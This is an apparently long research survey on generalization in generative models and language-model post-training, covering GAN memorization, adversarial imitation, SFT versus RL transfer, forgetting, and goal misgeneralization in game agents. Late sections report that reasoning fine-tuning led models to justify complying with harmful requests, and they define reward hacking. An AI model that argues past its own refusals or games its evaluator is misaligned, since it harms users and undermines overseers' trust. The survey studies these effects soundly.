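Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox to test how varied the pictures from real generators are. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. If a generator can make N equally likely pictures, a batch of about √N of them has a good chance of containing a duplicate. Arora and Zhang drew batches, had a program find the 20 most similar pairs in each, and checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates. If batches of size s contained a duplicate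 at least half the time, they estimated that the generator could make at most about s² different pictures.

They first tested generators trained on CelebA, a set of just over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. For DCGAN, a standard GAN design, repeats appeared in batches of about 400, which implies fewer than 160,000 different faces. For ALI, a design that also trains an encoder to map pictures back to codes, repeats appeared only in batches of 1,000, which implies about a million. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, variety differed greatly between classes. A strong generator of the time produced a repeat within 50 cars or 50 frogs, but took 500 aeroplanes or 500 ships to do so. A repeat within 50 cars implies about 2,500 different cars, fewer than the 6,000 pictures of cars in the dataset.

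The duplicates did not closely resemble any training picture, so the generators were repeating images they had not copied from the training set. Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of different sizes. The estimated variety of the generated images grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. This is roughly consistent with the theorem, though they called the experiment a crude first test.

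The birthday test can fail a generator that makes billions of different pictures. If one picture appeared 10% of the time, the generator would often fail with only 20 samples. Arora and Zhang consider such unevenness a fault in its own right, and they found an example in one DCGAN, where about 5% of the bedrooms contained the same noise pattern. They also tried the test on variational autoencoders, which learn by approximately maximizing the probability of the training pictures, but the faces were too blurry to tell whether two were the same, so the test could not provide a comparison with imitation.

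Attempts to fix the game had mixed results. Arora, Ge and colleagues trained mixtures of several generators and discriminators, and five of each raised a standard quality score on CIFAR-10 from 7.16 to 7.72. On faces, a mixture of three still produced duplicates in batches of about 400, as a single DCGAN did. The encoder in ALI seems to have helped in practice, but Arora, Risteski and Zhang (2017) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* that ALI's kind of objective cannot rule out mode collapse either.

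### The case for a limited discriminator

A discriminator with unlimited power would create a different problem, because it could reject every new picture, however realistic, for not being in the training set. The generator could then satisfy it only by reproducing the training set. The discriminator could do this because a finite sample consists of isolated points, so in a high-dimensional space it has the maximum possible Jensen–Shannon divergence from the smooth distribution it was drawn from.

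Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, draw the opposite lesson from the result by Arora, Ge and colleagues. If a limited discriminator can hardly distinguish the training set from the wider distribution, it gives the generator little incentive to copy the training set, and training can approach the true distribution first. To isolate the discriminator's contribution, Yang and E replaced the generator with a probability density that could change freely at every point. They measured error as the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. After training time t on n examples, the error is at most

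a/√t + b t/√n

where a and b do not depend on t or n. The first term is what the model has still to learn, and it shrinks with time. The second comes from accidental features of the particular examples, and it grows with time. The best moment to stop is when t is proportional to n^(1/3), and the error is then proportional to n^(−1/6). Halving it takes 64 times as many examples. If the model instead copied its n examples, the error would shrink only as about n^(−1/d), where d is the number of colour values. For d = 12,288, halving it would take about 2^12,288 times as many examples.

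These rates assume that the discriminator learns much faster than the density. When both learn at the same speed, the best error is proportional to n^(−1/8). In both cases, training without end eventually reproduces the examples, so the benefit depends on stopping early. The model also has no generator network, so it can't show how much a real generator adds to mode collapse or protects against copying.

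The two readings are compatible because Arora, Ge and colleagues describe which generators a discriminator would accept, while Yang and E describe which distributions training passes through on the way to such a generator. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) proves that a moderate number of examples is enough to get both variety and generalization if the discriminators are good at telling apart the distributions that the generator can produce, even if they can't tell apart all possible distributions.

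Evidence also suggests that real generators capture more than their training pictures, even when their output lacks variety. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, trained GANs on the same pictures as a set of image classifiers, then tested the classifiers on generated pictures. Accuracy on these closely tracked accuracy on real test pictures. They tried this simple method on six tasks from a competition to predict how well classifiers generalize, and on four of them it beat all of the top three teams. If the generators had only copied the training set, the classifiers would have scored nearly 100% on the generated pictures and the prediction would have failed.

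### Memorizing pictures that the generator never received

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that generators might have a statistical advantage because parts of the training pictures are never copied directly into their parameters. But a generator can still reproduce a picture that only its discriminator received, because the gradient from the discriminator can move the generator's output toward that picture.

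Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain how this happens. Even if the generator matched the real distribution perfectly, its pictures would differ from the training pictures, and training would still label them as fake. A large enough discriminator can memorize these labels, giving high scores to the training pictures and low scores everywhere else. The score then rises from a generated picture towards a nearby training picture.

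The pull becomes stronger as a generated picture gets closer to a real one. If the discriminator always scores the two at least 0.1 apart, the average slope between them is at least 0.1 divided by their distance. That is at least 0.1 at a distance of 1 and at least 10 at a distance of 0.01. A generated picture very close to a real one can dominate the average over a batch and move many others in the same direction, so an overfitted discriminator can cause mode collapse as well as copying. Thanh-Tung and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing steep slopes along paths between generated and real pictures.

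*Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (Shateri, Messina and colleagues, 2023) shows a discriminator overfitting in this way during training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At first it gave high scores to both training digits and unseen test digits, and low scores to generated ones. By the 100th pass through the training data, all three kinds scored about the same. Several hundred passes later, training digits scored high again, while test digits and generated digits both scored low, even though the generated digits still looked realistic.

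Shateri and colleagues review attacks that try to determine whether a given picture was in a GAN's training set. Attacks with access to the discriminator have reached 100% accuracy in some cases. Most attacks on the generator do little better than guessing, although one worked well when the training set was small. These results suggest that the discriminator memorizes more than the generator does.

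Direct tests of generators have produced conflicting results, partly because they measure different things. Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection*, found that pictures from BigGAN, a large GAN, were closer to their nearest training pictures than new real pictures were, which they regard as memorization. When they updated the generator without the generated pictures that were too close to a training picture, the measured memorization fell, in many cases without any loss of quality. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019) instead searches for the input z that makes the generator's output closest to a given picture, and checks whether the match is closer for training pictures than for unseen ones. Zhang and colleagues cite its finding that GANs do not memorize their training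 sets.

*The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that closeness to training examples shows copying. Majhi and Bagchi built a model that never received its supposed training set and instead sampled from a narrower version of the true distribution. The standard data-copying test, which Bai and colleagues also used, gave strong evidence of copying. The model's samples were near the centre of the distribution, so they were closer than usual to every real point, whether or not that point was in the training set. A GAN that leaves out unusual pictures could produce the same result, so a positive result may reflect low variety rather than memorization.

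Majhi and Bagchi instead pool the training pictures with an equal number of held-out ones, shuffle the labels many times, and check whether the samples resemble the real training pictures more than those labelled as training pictures by the shuffling. For the narrow model, the p-value was 0.91, which gave no sign of copying. They also counted copies, defined as samples much closer to a training picture than real pictures usually are to one another. Thirteen GANs and variational autoencoders, trained on 50 to 50,000 pictures, produced none.

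Small diffusion models, by contrast, often copied their training pictures when they had few to learn from. A diffusion model learns from examples by restoring real pictures that have had noise added, and then makes new pictures from pure noise. With 100 training pictures, 483 of 500 samples were copies, and with 500 training pictures, 103 were. With 1,000, one run produced two copies and another produced six. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) attributes the higher risk in diffusion models to this denoising objective, which a model with enough capacity can satisfy best by reproducing the training set. But learning from examples cannot be the whole explanation, because variational autoencoders also learn from examples and copied nothing in Majhi and Bagchi's tests.

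Much larger searches do find copies. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), researchers drew about a million samples from 16 diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 and recovered 1,280 different training pictures, 2.5% of the dataset. From 175 million samples of Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, they recovered 94 by a strict measure of distance. Nearly all of these had appeared at least 100 times in the training data. The researchers also extracted training pictures from GANs, though diffusion models exposed more.

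Majhi and Bagchi found no copies from the GANs they tested, which rules out frequent copying by those GANs but not occasional copying. At the rate found for CIFAR-10, 500 samples from a diffusion model would contain fewer than one newly recovered picture on average, and their own diffusion model trained on all 50,000 pictures also produced no copies. *Black-Box Training Data Identification in GANs via Detector Networks* (2023) reports a larger search, in which at least a million samples from GANs trained on genetic data contained no exact copy of a whole training sequence.

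### Adversarial imitation

The same arrangement can train a policy to act like an expert, a method Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016 as generative adversarial imitation learning. The discriminator learns to tell the expert's records, which pair situations with the actions taken, from the policy's. The policy trains on the discriminator's scores by reinforcement learning. Because the training program can't differentiate through the environment in which the policy acts, the policy gets only scores, without the detailed gradient that an image generator receives.

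This is a borderline case, because the policy receives only verdicts while the evaluator receives examples of what to do. The aim is still imitation. Suppose the three-answer policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the expert gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. An ideal discriminator then scores them 0.125, 0.5 and 0.875. A common reward is log(D/(1 − D)), where D is the discriminator's score. With an ideal discriminator, this equals the log of the ratio of the expert's probability to the policy's, so the rewards are −1.95, 0 and +1.95. On-policy distillation from a teacher with the expert's probabilities gives the same rewards and the same average step, but it computes the rewards directly from the teacher's probabilities, whereas the discriminator has to estimate them from examples.

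The policy's average reward is −KL(policy‖expert). This direction of the divergence is mode-seeking, so an adversarial imitator can learn only one of an expert's several habits. Like other learners that receive only verdicts, it also depends on exploration.

Since late 2025, researchers have used this approach with language models that had already learned to write by imitation, so it affects only a late stage of their training. In generative adversarial distillation, the discriminator learns to tell a stronger model's answers from the student's. This is useful when developers can see the stronger model's text but not its token probabilities. Another method, relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization, is for tasks that have expert answers but no program to check new ones. A critic compares an expert's answer with the policy's and tries to pick out the expert's, and the policy earns reward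 when the critic fails. The expert answers come without reasoning, so the policy has to develop the reasoning through its own attempts.

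## Which kind of training transfers better to new problems

Most language models learn from verdicts only after they have learned by imitation. Researchers can therefore copy a partly trained model, continue imitation in one copy and train the other on verdicts, then test both on new problems. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known such comparison in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, whose title has become a slogan. Like all the experiments in this section, it covers only the last stage of training.

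### A card game and a walk through New York

Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts both text and pictures. The raw model's answers were rambling and not in the required format, and reinforcement learning alone never improved it, so they began with some SFT. They then continued SFT on one copy of the model and switched another to reinforcement learning, using equal computing power for each.

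In the card game, the model gets four playing cards and must combine their numbers into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule in both cases. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions along real streets. It gave its turns as compass directions, such as "northeast", in training and as relative directions, such as "slightly left", in the test. Both tasks had a text version and a version with pictures. Two further tests kept the rules and changed only the pictures, from black suits to red ones and from New York to routes in nine cities.

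| Test | Shared starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, new card values (text) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, new card values (pictures) | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, relative directions (text) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, relative directions (pictures) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card game, red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

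The rows for relative directions count correct steps, and the others count whole tasks. Reinforcement learning does better in every row, but some rows are weaker evidence than others. The test in other cities has only 18 routes, so the drop after SFT is one route and the gain after RL is eleven. In the picture version of the card game, SFT never worked well even under the trained rule. Ten more runs with other settings never exceeded 30%, so those scores are little evidence of how well a skill transfers once a model has learned it.

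Besides a score, the RL copy got a short message explaining each wrong attempt at a hand of cards and could try again, up to five times. For equal computing power, accuracy under the new card values rose by 0.5 percentage points when the model had one attempt and by 6 points when it had ten. The SFT copy had trained on single correct answers, but when Chu and colleagues tried SFT on records that included mistakes and the checker's messages, accuracy under the new rule still fell. They concluded that memorization comes from SFT itself and not from the data, but later studies dispute this part of their argument.

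An earlier paper by Kirk and colleagues, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), found a similar result for training on human preferences. Its RLHF models performed better than its SFT models on new kinds of input, but their answers were less varied.

"Generalizes" can mean that a model still follows its instructions when their wording or conventions change, that it has learned a method that also works on harder problems or in other subjects, or only that it has kept the abilities it had before. The test with new card values mixes the first two meanings, because counting a king as 13 contradicts the convention from training and also introduces a number that never appeared in training.

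### Following changed instructions

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the collapse after SFT and looked for its cause. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,981 correct moves, each with the answer up, down, left or right. The model then solved 98% of new puzzles of the same kind, but none when the prompt renamed the moves, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4.

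The model may have failed because it could no longer solve the puzzle, or because it kept answering in the old words. To find out which, Lin and colleagues wrote prompts that asked for the new names while the scoring program accepted only the old ones. The model solved 93% of these puzzles, so it still had the skill but was ignoring the instruction to use the new names. If an instruction is the same in every example, a policy that ignores it fits the examples as well as one that follows it.

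Lin and colleagues addressed this by varying the instructions, while still training with plain SFT. For each training example, they replaced the names of the moves with four random words and explained the new words in the prompt. The model then solved 84% to 92% of the puzzles with renamed moves, but none of those in which the scoring program accepted only the old words.

Verdicts also fail to separate a policy that reads the rule from one that assumes kings count as 10. If kings count as 10 throughout training, both earn identical scores. The starting policy probably determines which behaviour results, as it does for other behaviour that verdicts leave open. Before RL began, the model in the navigation task got 81% of its steps right with relative directions, and RL improved on that. When Chu and colleagues started RL from a copy that heavy SFT had reduced to less than 1%, the ability did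 not come back. In these experiments, RL seems to have preserved the habit of reading instructions but been unable to create it.

Part of RL's apparent advantage may also come from reasoning before answering. Lin and colleagues started RL from a model that had imitated written-out reasoning for ten steps, and the resulting models solved 55% to 76% of the renamed puzzles. Models that instead kept imitating such reasoning, with the same fixed prompt, solved 22% to 80%, depending on the new names. With a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, imitating reasoning beat RL under all three renamings, but the RL-trained model solved only 43% of the ordinary puzzles, so it had never properly learned the task.

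RL clearly handles changed instructions better than one kind of imitation, which is copying bare answers under a single fixed prompt. A developer who can vary the training prompts has little reason to expect RL to do better in this respect.

### Solving harder problems

Varied prompts did not help with harder problems. To separate the two difficulties in the card game, Lin and colleagues tested some card values that had appeared in training under other names, such as 7, and some that had not appeared in training at all, such as 12. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B.

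| Last stage of training | Trained rule | Face cards = 7 | Face cards = 12 | Some numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on bare answers | 61% | 25% | 7% | 2% | 0% |
| The same, with varied rules | 78% | 70% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| SFT on written-out reasoning | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 26% |
| The same, with varied rules | 96% | 93% | 90% | 84% | 29% |
| Some SFT on reasoning, then RL | 93% | 87% | 82% | 69% | 22% |

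When trained on varied rules, a model that had copied bare answers could treat a king as worth 7 but still couldn't calculate with a 12. Copying reasoning solved both problems, presumably because the examples then showed how to search for a formula, a method that works for any numbers. The models trained by imitation in the study by Chu and colleagues had no long reasoning to copy, so both problems may have contributed to their failure with kings worth 13.

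The table does not show that imitation is better than RL. Lin and colleagues describe varied rules only for the imitators, so the fairest comparison is between the third row and the last, where the gap is smaller. On Llama with five cards, RL reached 37%, while the best imitator reached 23%. More importantly, the written-out reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained by RL on the same task, and they had discarded its wrong answers. The experiment shows that imitation can pass on a general method, but verdicts had helped produce the method the imitators copied.

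### Carrying a method to other subjects

Imitation may also have a poor reputation because researchers often stopped training too soon. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct answers. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics but only slightly better at coding and science, and it was worse at following instructions. Earlier studies had reported the same pattern.

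Ren and colleagues then extended training to eight passes. On most tests outside mathematics, scores fell at first, then recovered and ended above those of the original model. The model's answers at first grew very long as it kept pursuing unproductive paths, then became shorter and more often correct. Ren and colleagues interpret this as the model learning the surface features of long reasoning first and its substance only later.

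Repeating the same problems seems to help even when the total amount of training is unchanged. With the number of training steps and the batch size fixed, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. Training for too long can cause overfitting, but clear signs of it appeared only with 16 passes and a high learning rate that never decreased.

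Ren and colleagues also varied the examples. The scores are for Qwen3-14B after eight passes, on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), programming (LiveCodeBench), science (GPQA-Diamond) and instruction following (IFEval).

| Examples | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
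| The same, with the long reasoning removed | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions to the same problems | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| A number game with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The last row is the most surprising because Countdown, a number game much like the card game, contains no science or programming. The player only has to reach a target from a few given numbers. But its examples contain a lot of trying, checking and backing up, which apparently helped in other subjects. The human-written solutions were often short and left out steps, and copying them made the model worse at nearly everything. A study that used such data would have concluded that SFT doesn't transfer.

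The same examples helped weaker models far less. A model with 1.7 billion parameters improved little or got worse on every test and kept writing long answers to the end. InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger than Qwen3-14B but reasoned worse before fine-tuning, gained less than a point in mathematics from the Countdown examples. A model probably needs to know a good deal about a subject before a habit of checking its work, learned on another task, helps it there.

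Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on the same questions, with the same batch size and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on general abilities were mixed. They do not conclude from this that SFT is better in general, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO depends heavily on the design of the reward.

### What the examples have to be like

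Three more studies changed the examples and left the SFT method alone, and all three closed or reversed the gap with RL.

A model in RL may write many solutions to each question over a training run, while an SFT dataset often contains only one per question. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave SFT as many correct solutions as RL had used, which greatly improved its transfer. When they matched the total number of attempts instead, SFT transferred as well as RL. They suggest that a larger set of solutions includes more of the rare methods, and that these carry over to new problems. They also found that a careful mixture of sources worked much better than solutions from a larger model alone, and that SFT outperformed RL when trained on a large mixed dataset.

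RL and SFT also differ in the difficulty of the questions they learn from. GRPO learns mainly from questions of medium difficulty, because it makes no update when all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, whereas SFT uses every example. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether this filtering explains RL's advantage in models that take images as input. They had each model try every training question eight times and sorted the questions into easy (all correct), medium (some correct) and hard (none correct). They then ran SFT separately on each kind, using the same number of questions and training steps.

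Training on hard examples raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on photographs of ordinary objects from 78% to 85%, but lowered its accuracy on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of such objects from 57% to 43%. Examples of medium difficulty gave the same improvement on photographs and a slight one on the artistic pictures. Even when hard examples made up only 5% of the data, accuracy on the artistic pictures was nearly four points lower than without them.

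Hard examples also produced the largest gradients, which fits the one-over-probability multiplier in the imitation step. Wu and colleagues cancelled that multiplier in mathematics training, and they report that their correction also helps in programming and in tasks with pictures.

Lu and colleagues then compared complete training runs on four test sets that differed from the training data. Ordinary SFT averaged 57.6%, GRPO 59.5%, SFT on medium examples 60.4%, and SFT on easy and medium examples 61.1% (the paper gives 62.1%, but its four scores average 61.1%). The filter therefore explains much, though perhaps not all, of the gap. These runs trained only a small set of added parameters. When Lu and colleagues trained all the parameters of a three-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the artistic pictures was 35% after SFT, 45% after SFT on medium examples, and 51% after GRPO.

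A learner may be unable to reproduce some examples. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, call an expert realizable if the student could, with the right parameters, behave exactly as the expert does. They created such experts by training a model with GRPO, then trained the original model by SFT on the expert's outputs. The student matched the expert on Countdown and two sets of mathematics problems, with fewer samples than the expert's RL had needed. On-policy distillation from the same expert was neither more accurate nor faster than SFT. This counts against the older view that imitators fall behind mainly because small errors accumulate over a long task.

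SFT fell well short when the examples came from elsewhere. For Countdown, Zhang and colleagues used the bare solutions as examples. For school mathematics, they used answers from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that answers over 95% of the questions correctly. SFT on such examples also transferred worse to changed versions of Countdown.

Their theory explains how a better expert can be a worse teacher. Suppose an expert solves 95% of problems by a shortcut that the student can't reproduce, and 5% by a slow method that it can. Of 1,000 examples, only 50 are useful to the student, and SFT trains mostly on the other 950. In on-policy distillation, the student tries the slow method itself, and the expert still gives it a higher probability than a wrong answer. It is less clear whether the students in the experiments were truly unable to represent the outside examples. A small model can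 surely learn to output a short formula, and those examples may just have been unlike anything it usually wrote.

Taken together, this work is good evidence that a model can learn a method by copying examples and apply it to new problems. Learning from verdicts still has an important practical advantage. In RL, the policy automatically trains on many examples that are within its reach and suitably difficult, whereas a developer who relies on imitation has to arrange all of this. The evidence is limited to models of at most 27 billion parameters and comes mostly from problems with checkable answers. It is a separate question whether verdicts can teach a model to combine known skills in ways that no example contained.

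### Keeping old abilities

RL's clearest advantage over SFT is that the model keeps more of its earlier abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They used the same prompts for SFT and GRPO, and gave GRPO no KL penalty. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, in areas such as common sense, general knowledge and programming. Because gentler training reduces both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-off each method could reach. Earlier abilities stayed almost unchanged with RL as the new one improved, but declined with SFT. The decline was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss elsewhere.

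The amount of forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's outputs on the new task, measured by KL divergence from the starting model. To study this, Shenfeld and colleagues used a network small enough to train to completion. Shown a handwritten digit, it had to name any digit that was also even or also odd, so for a 4 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. Forgetting was measured by how much the network lost of its earlier ability to recognize items of clothing. A single curve relating KL divergence to forgetting fitted both SFT and RL and explained 96% of the variation. A similar curve for the language models explained 71%.

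The three-answer policy shows why the two methods move a policy different distances. It starts with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for answers A, B and C, and both B and C are correct. If it copies a demonstrator who always answers C, its divergence from the starting policy is log 10, or 2.30. Training on verdicts in small steps brings the probabilities to about 0.01, 0.92 and 0.07, a divergence of 1.34. The nearest policy that is always right has probabilities of 0, 2/3 and 1/3, and its divergence is 1.20.

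Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a policy gradient with pass/fail rewards converges to this nearest policy. Their proof treats training as a series of rounds, each of which fits the policy completely to its own approved outputs. When training takes small steps and draws new outputs each time, as in the example, B's growing lead moves the policy somewhat further from its starting point, but not as far as training on the demonstrator's examples would.

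If forgetting depends on how far training shifts a model's outputs, a model trained on suitable examples should forget no more than one trained with RL. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed this in two ways. For the small network, they calculated the correct labels closest to its existing outputs, and SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model gave the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as RL. Zhang and colleagues found only minor forgetting when the examples came from an RL-trained version of the same model, and much more when they came from outside. RL therefore causes less forgetting because it trains on outputs close to what the model already produces. It is still unknown why a large shift on one task should damage performance on another.

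Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for an explanation inside the models. They trained copies of the same model by SFT and by RL on the same mathematics data. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 40% to about 70% on a mathematics test with either method. But its accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 78% to 30% after SFT and only to 76% after RL.

Shi and colleagues then used a sparse crosscoder, which breaks down the internal activity of several models into a shared list of features, each active on only a few inputs. SFT created many new features and removed many of the original model's, mostly early in training. RL changed fewer features, and did so gradually.

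To test whether certain features mattered for transfer, researchers selected questions that an RL model answered correctly but the original model did not. They found 50 features in one RL model and 16 in another that were more active on such questions across five tests. Switching these features off made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, and strengthening them in the original models led those models to answer 12% to 56% correctly.

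These interventions are less conclusive than they look. Shi and colleagues chose questions on which switching features off could only lower the RL models' scores and strengthening them could only raise the original models' scores. On a question with four options, a model that switched at random from its wrong answer to another option would be right a third of the time, and several of the gains are about that size. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the amount of change in their small network's internal activity explained little more than half of the variation in forgetting, making it a much weaker predictor than KL divergence.

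The SFT models may also have been tested too early in training. Shi and colleagues saved five checkpoints, one for each fifth of a pass through the data, which implies a single pass. Ren and colleagues found that SFT models had not yet recovered at that point. Longer training might have restored some of what seemed lost, but nobody has run that comparison on the same models.

Longer training did not restore the models' safety. Ren and colleagues gave their models 300 harmful requests and found that SFT on mathematics with long reasoning made them comply much more often. Training on the same answers without the reasoning had a much smaller effect. The original models often refused at once. After training on long reasoning, they tended to begin with a warning, justify helping, for instance "for educational purposes", and then give the harmful details. By a rule-based count, 67% of Qwen3-14B's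 responses followed this pattern, compared with 31% after training without the reasoning and 6% before any fine-tuning.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, and treated their own refusals as another obstacle. If so, the loss of safety was itself a form of transfer. Ren and colleagues did not run the safety comparison with RL, so we don't know whether learning the same persistence from verdicts would have weakened refusals as much.

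### Less varied answers

Kirk and colleagues found that outputs became less varied after RLHF. This fits the tendency of training on scores to concentrate on a few high-scoring outputs rather than cover the full range of good ones. Accuracy on a single attempt doesn't measure this loss of variety, and can even make it look like progress.

Suppose one model always solves the same 60 of 100 problems and never the rest, while another has a 40% chance of solving each of the 100. With one attempt per problem, the first model solves 60 and the second about 40. With eight attempts per problem and a program that picks out any correct answer, the first still solves 60 and the second about 98. The first model would look better in most of the comparisons above, but the second would be more useful for a search where many attempts are practical. The second would also be a better starting point for further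 training on verdicts, because it would sometimes solve the 40 problems that the first always fails and so can't learn from.

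## Overgeneralization of rewarded behaviour

Overgeneralization occurs when a policy carries a behaviour that the evaluator correctly rewarded in training into cases where that behaviour is wrong. The policy can keep its skills in a new situation and still use them for the wrong purpose. In reward hacking, by contrast, a policy gets high scores by exploiting a kind of output that the evaluator scores higher than its designers would. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple way to distinguish the two, which is to score the unwanted behaviour with the reward used in training. Reward hacking still scores well, while overgeneralization scores badly because the evaluator was right and the policy had learned to pursue something else.

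Langosco and colleagues' main example is an agent that learned the video game CoinRun from verdicts alone. The agent starts at the left of each level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Every verdict in training had been correct, but fetching the coin and running right had always earned the same verdict.

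The coin seems to have had little influence on the agent. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels, while a program that chose at random between running right and jumping right got it in 55.5%. Langosco and colleagues also let their agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, to test whether the wall attracted it. The agent kept going right in all 114 trials. Yet its critic, the part that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Two parts of the agent had learned from the same correct verdicts to rely on different features, neither of them the coin.

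More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. An agent trained to find cheese near the top-right corner of a maze needed more variation, and kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

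A feature can mislead an agent even if it matches the reward imperfectly. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use.

Scoring an agent's behaviour with its training reward does not always show whether the behaviour is a mistake. One agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The training reward does not specify which of the two objects should earn points, so whether the choice was a mistake depends on what the designers intended.

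### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents started from random parameters and learned only from verdicts. Each had to find an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a new maze every time. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 copies of them then trained on a second object, giving 108 agents. Others trained with an extra, unrewarded object in the maze, bringing the total to 298.

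Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. The test used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and each agent had 100 attempts at every pair. The objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had pursued in training.

The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. Across all 298 agents, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time, excluding near-ties. Training did not require this consistency, since no agent had to choose between two rewarded objects during training.

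Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Agents trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first, even those the second lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, agents came to value it more, and they learned to value the second object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have.

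To predict all this from an agent's training history, Brown and Young replaced the agent's 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers, w. An object's features form a vector φ with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere. The object's value is

v = φ · Sw

where S is a table that determines how fast the agent learns about each feature and how far learning about one affects another. The probability of reaching the object, when it is alone in the maze, is σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Simulated training on a goal g raises this probability by gradient ascent, with an entropy bonus of strength τ that keeps it below certainty. The gradient is

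(1 − τv) σ(v) (1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ(g)

The update to w always points along Sᵀφ(g), and it vanishes when the current goal's value v equals 1/τ. Each stage of training therefore moves w only in that direction until v reaches 1/τ. Other objects gain or lose value according to their similarity to the goal, given in the table SSᵀ.

Brown and Young fitted S, τ and a common starting value to the agents' choices. The fitted parameters give the following values, where reaching nothing has a value of 0.

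| Object | Before training | After red cross | After red cross, then red ring | After red ring only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | −1.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 | −0.5 |
| Blue cross | −1.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.8 |
| Red ring | −2.0 | −1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

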